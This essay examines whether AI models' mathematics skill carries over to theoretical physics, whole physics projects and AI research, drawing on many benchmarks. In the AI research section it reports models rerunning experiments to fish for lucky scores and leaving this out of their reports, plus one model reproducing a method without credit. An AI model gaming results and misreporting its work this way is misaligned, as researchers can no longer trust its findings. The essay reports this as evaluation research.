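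For example, suppose a pretrained model solves a problem on 1 attempt in 100, and after training it solves the problem on 60. The original model already has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts, but the ability will look new to anyone who lets each model answer only once. The paper also reports that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during training, so a model may become reliable on one problem while losing its rare successes on another. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning. Together with Huan and colleagues' results, this suggests that the method that can widen a model's reasoning may also damage its other skills.

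*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with if the training follows a curriculum, which usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones. This might help because practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on a harder one above zero, giving training some successes to build on.

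A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so in a sense no training can take it beyond its original range. In practice, it matters whether the model would find the proof in a thousand attempts or would need more than anyone could ever run.

Whether mathematical ability carries over to other research depends largely on what a model learns from its mathematics training. It might learn habits, such as checking its steps and dropping an approach that fails, that would help in any field it already knows something about. Mathematics seems less likely to teach it which part of a laboratory apparatus usually causes problems.

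None of these experiments tests anything close to research. Huan and colleagues used a small model and tested it with short questions. Transfer could be stronger in a much larger model, which has more knowledge from pretraining for new habits to apply to. It could also be harder to notice, because the developer will already have trained the model on programming, science and office work. OpenAI has not released two versions of GPT-6 Astra that differ only in whether they were trained to solve mathematics problems, so nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on a leading model.

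### Why scores rise together

There is much better evidence that models strong in mathematics are also strong in other fields. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so models that rank high in one field tend to rank high in others.

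Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model reproduces most of the scores well. "Claudiness" is a nickname for the main pattern that remains after accounting for that number.

Psychologists use a similar method to study people. As Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The idea is harder to apply to models. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models found a single general factor, while another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It argues that such an analysis needs a set of tests covering most of the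 relevant abilities, which took psychologists decades to develop for people.

High correlations can also arise without any transfer. Suppose a company releases a new model every year and doubles both the mathematics and the law in its training data each time, but practice in one field has no effect on skill in the other. Each model will still beat the one before it in both fields, so the rank correlation between the two will be exactly 1. To find out whether mathematics improves legal work, someone would have to change the mathematics training and leave the legal training alone. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period look more closely related than they are among current models. Epoch AI gives FrontierMath as one example.

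Current models do rank differently in the two fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, calculated a separate version of the index for each. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Astra was ahead on the overall index, 166 to 164. These gaps are small on a scale where GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released about a year earlier. Still, anyone choosing a programming assistant by its mathematics score would have picked Astra, even though Fable scored higher in software engineering.

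A forecaster can use the correlations without knowing what causes them. As long as companies keep training models on all kinds of tasks, a record score in mathematics suggests that record scores in other benchmarked fields will soon follow. But this holds only for work that benchmarks cover. Tests of whole research projects are newer, and models score much lower on them.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

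Theoretical physics is a natural place to look for transfer because so much of it is mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research-level problems collected from specialists, each with an answer that a program can check. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI, while a physicist from a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

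One problem concerns a model of a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper works out a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both found the relevant formulas but used the five-dimensional versions.

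GPT-6 Astra solved this problem and 48 others, at an average cost of about $2.30. It failed only on a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve, which no other model solved either. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but each time the specialists found a mistake in their own solution. Without internet access, Astra still solved 46, including problems that depend on formulas from particular papers, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without the internet. The researchers ran each model only once, so differences of a few problems mean little.

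The result is strong evidence that skill in checkable work isn't limited to pure mathematics. It doesn't show that the skill came from mathematics, since Astra had clearly learned a great deal of physics too. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a known technique extends a known result. They say that AI agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that a physicist has to construct a theory, decide what to ask of it and turn that question into a definite calculation before there is a problem like the ones in their test.

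They add that a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for a simpler one that is just as interesting, and that current agents are bad at this. When asked for new problems, agents tended to dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. The researchers acknowledge that these are impressions from their own work and that they can't quantify them. But there is similar evidence from a test that covers more of the research process.

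### Whole projects in physics

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks in theoretical, computational and experimental physics, which 42 physicists created from their own research. The AI agent gets a short brief like one a professor might give at the start of a project, with data files where necessary but no method. It has ten hours to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The original projects took about 270 days and over 140 hours of work on average, or more than 8,000 hours in all.

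A program compares the agent's numerical results with the physicists' own. Another AI agent then grades the agent's paper and the work behind it against criteria the physicists wrote. To pass, an attempt has to get all the numbers right and meet every essential criterion. The physicists' own papers scored 96% on average under the same grading, so the criteria were not impossibly strict.

GPT-6 Astra passed on 39 of its 168 attempts, or 23%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 46 passes (27%). Astra got all the numbers right on only 66 attempts (39%), so most of its failures didn't depend on how its papers were judged. Astra had scored 98% on TheoPhysEval, which covers the same field and uses a program to check the answers.

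The two stages seem to require partly different abilities. Google's Gemini 4 Argon got the numbers right on 31% of its attempts, nearly as often as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (33%), but passed overall on only 8%, compared with 20% for Sol. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. But when Claude Opus 5.5 regraded Astra's attempts from an earlier round, it gave the same verdict on almost all of them.

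Physicists also read 168 attempts that Astra had made at a slightly lower reasoning setting, and classified the failures. In 48% of the failed attempts, Astra had not reasoned rigorously enough. For instance, it might check a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. In 34% it lacked physical intuition. It could fail to identify the main source of error in an experiment because it didn't realise how important that source was, even though it understood it well. In 27% it handled the literature poorly. Mistakes in physics or calculation were not the main problem. The physicists also found that nine attempts had been unfairly marked as failures. Correcting these raised the pass rate for that set from 15% to 20%, still far below 98%.

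All the agents worked on computers in the cloud, so even the experimental tasks tested planning and analysis, not laboratory work such as aligning a laser or working out why a sample was contaminated. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a broader test, whose 11 fields include biology and materials science. That score also covers fields such as law and chip design, so it doesn't show how far behind AI is in the laboratory sciences.

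### Research on AI itself

AI research is the other field that matters most for timelines. Yudkowsky expected AI to become very good at it because its results can be tested, and machine learning has many tasks that a program can score. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, where the goal is to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had 18 models try to improve the optimiser, the part of training that adjusts the model's parameters, in 153 runs that lasted up to eight days. The company liked the task for its quick feedback but was not strongly convinced that the resulting methods would help train larger models.

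Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to find a new way to improve a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

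Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over an existing baseline, or 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeated runs in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. This is a serious problem in fields where measurements are noisy. In mathematics, Lean would have rejected a false proof, but here a researcher had to read the records to find out that the improvement was luck.

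Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly recreating SDPO without crediting the source, but still fell short of the original. Coming up with the idea was therefore not the only obstacle. Epoch AI used only one human invention for comparison, and a different one might have suited the models better.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert review instead of a fixed score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original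 papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had nevertheless done all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only for things like a software bug and a deadline extension. The researchers had asked colleagues for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

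The agent failed mainly in deciding what to do. For the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. It abandoned promising ideas because of small tests on hand-picked data, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The AI reviewers it had access to pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agent only added caveats and narrowed its claims, without reconsidering its basic approach.

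Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent and saw nearly all the same failures. However, neither project used a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

### One model across fields

Most of these studies tested different models, so differences in their results may come from the models rather than the tasks. The table below covers only GPT-6 Astra, starting with the results that are easiest to check. The last row is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often people judge an agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. Astra's score there comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

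| Task | How the result is checked | The task for a person | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | A program compares the final answer | A short research problem | 98% |
| TheoPhysEval | A program compares the final answer | About a day or less for a leading expert | 98% |
| FrontierPhysics, numbers only | A program runs a set of tests | Over 140 hours on average | 39% |
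| FrontierMath Erdős | Lean checks every step | Nobody had solved it | 3% |
| First Proof | Experts mark a written proof | A research question that its contributor had solved | 7 of 10 |
| FrontierPhysics, whole project | Tests, plus an AI grader with experts' criteria | Over 140 hours on average | 23% |
| Remote Labor Index | People compare the work with a professional's | A paid freelance project | about 21% |

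Small differences between rows mean little, because the set-ups vary and can change scores greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with a different program connecting it to the test, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report.

Astra's largest gains over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were in mathematics and physics. It solved two problems on FrontierMath Erdős, where Sol had solved none, and its pass rate on FrontierPhysics was 23%, compared with Sol's 7%. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave both models 61 on a broad index of intelligence, and Astra was only 2 points ahead on coding. On a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. This pattern would be expected if mathematical ability carries over mostly to neighbouring fields, but OpenAI had changed several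 parts of the training at once, so other causes are just as possible.

### Checking, length or judgement

The scores in the table don't fall steadily from top to bottom, as they would if ease of checking explained the pattern. Astra did far better on First Proof, where experts have to read every solution, than on FrontierMath Erdős, where a computer does the checking. In physics, its score fell from 98% to 39% although a program checked the answers both times.

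The model's ability to check its own work as it goes may matter more, as Greenblatt concluded about software. Agents in FrontierPhysics never see the tests that decide their score, so they have to devise their own checks, and the physicists found that these were often circular. Agents don't see the answers in TheoPhysEval either, but its problems extend known results by known techniques, so they have much more to compare their work with.

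The length of the task could also account for the gap in physics. Over 140 hours is roughly 18 working days. If a project consisted of 18 one-day calculations, all of which had to be right, a model that got 98% of them right would finish about 70% of its projects. If its true rate were 95%, which is easily consistent with a score of 49 out of 50, it would finish about 40%, almost exactly Astra's rate.

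But this arithmetic is valid only if failures are independent slips, and the physicists did not describe them that way. The length of a task also does not explain why models can complete months of software work, or why Kirgis and colleagues' agent went wrong in the first few hours of a six-day project.

The need for judgement best fits the reports from people who worked on these projects. The FrontierPhysics agents failed to identify which source of error mattered, and Kirgis and colleagues' agent failed to identify when an idea deserved a better test. Chandra and colleagues found that AI lacked a sense of which problems were worth solving. But "judgement" is a vague explanation, and it is easy to blame for a failure afterwards. Some of Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators thought the same behaviour showed a lack of creativity, or an inability to let go of an early belief. Judgement also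 does little to explain the 3% on Erdős's problems, which are hard in the ordinary sense that able people had tried and failed to solve them.

How much judgement a system needs, though, depends partly on how easily it can check its ideas. A system that can test a million ideas with very few resources doesn't need to identify the good ones in advance. Epoch AI's agents could also measure their results, but each measurement was noisy and used up part of a limited budget, so they had to choose their experiments well. On this account, AI does best where attempts take few resources and feedback is reliable, and judgement matters more as attempts take more resources or feedback becomes less reliable. That would explain why AI improved faster in mathematics and software than in research on training methods, even though all three have measurable results. This explanation is an inference from a handful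 of studies, none of which was designed to test it.

### What each view makes of the pattern

The low scores could still fit the general-ability view, because they may rise as FrontierMath scores did. Agents now run experiments, repair their tools and have the physics knowledge they need, all areas where sceptics expected them to fail. Astra also passed three times as many whole physics projects as the model before it. However, Greenblatt thought in April 2026 that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its other abilities, which would weaken this argument.

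The main evidence for the narrow-domain view is the contrast between 98% in mathematics and about 21% on freelance projects. Jacob Hilton's version of the view fits the detailed results best. In his version, a model's ability depends on how much practice is available, and no developer can give a model millions of complete physics projects to practise on. A cruder version, in which models succeed wherever a program can mark the answer, can't explain the 39% on FrontierPhysics or the 15% in Epoch AI's test.

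The correlations are consistent with the view that mathematics results are weak evidence of general research ability. If one number predicts most of a model's benchmark scores, its mathematics results add little for someone who already knows its other scores. Even the overall index is a poor guide to work outside benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

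Anyone who holds one of these three views has to allow for how quickly such figures go out of date. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Astra's score of about 21% was still high when OpenAI released the model in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.
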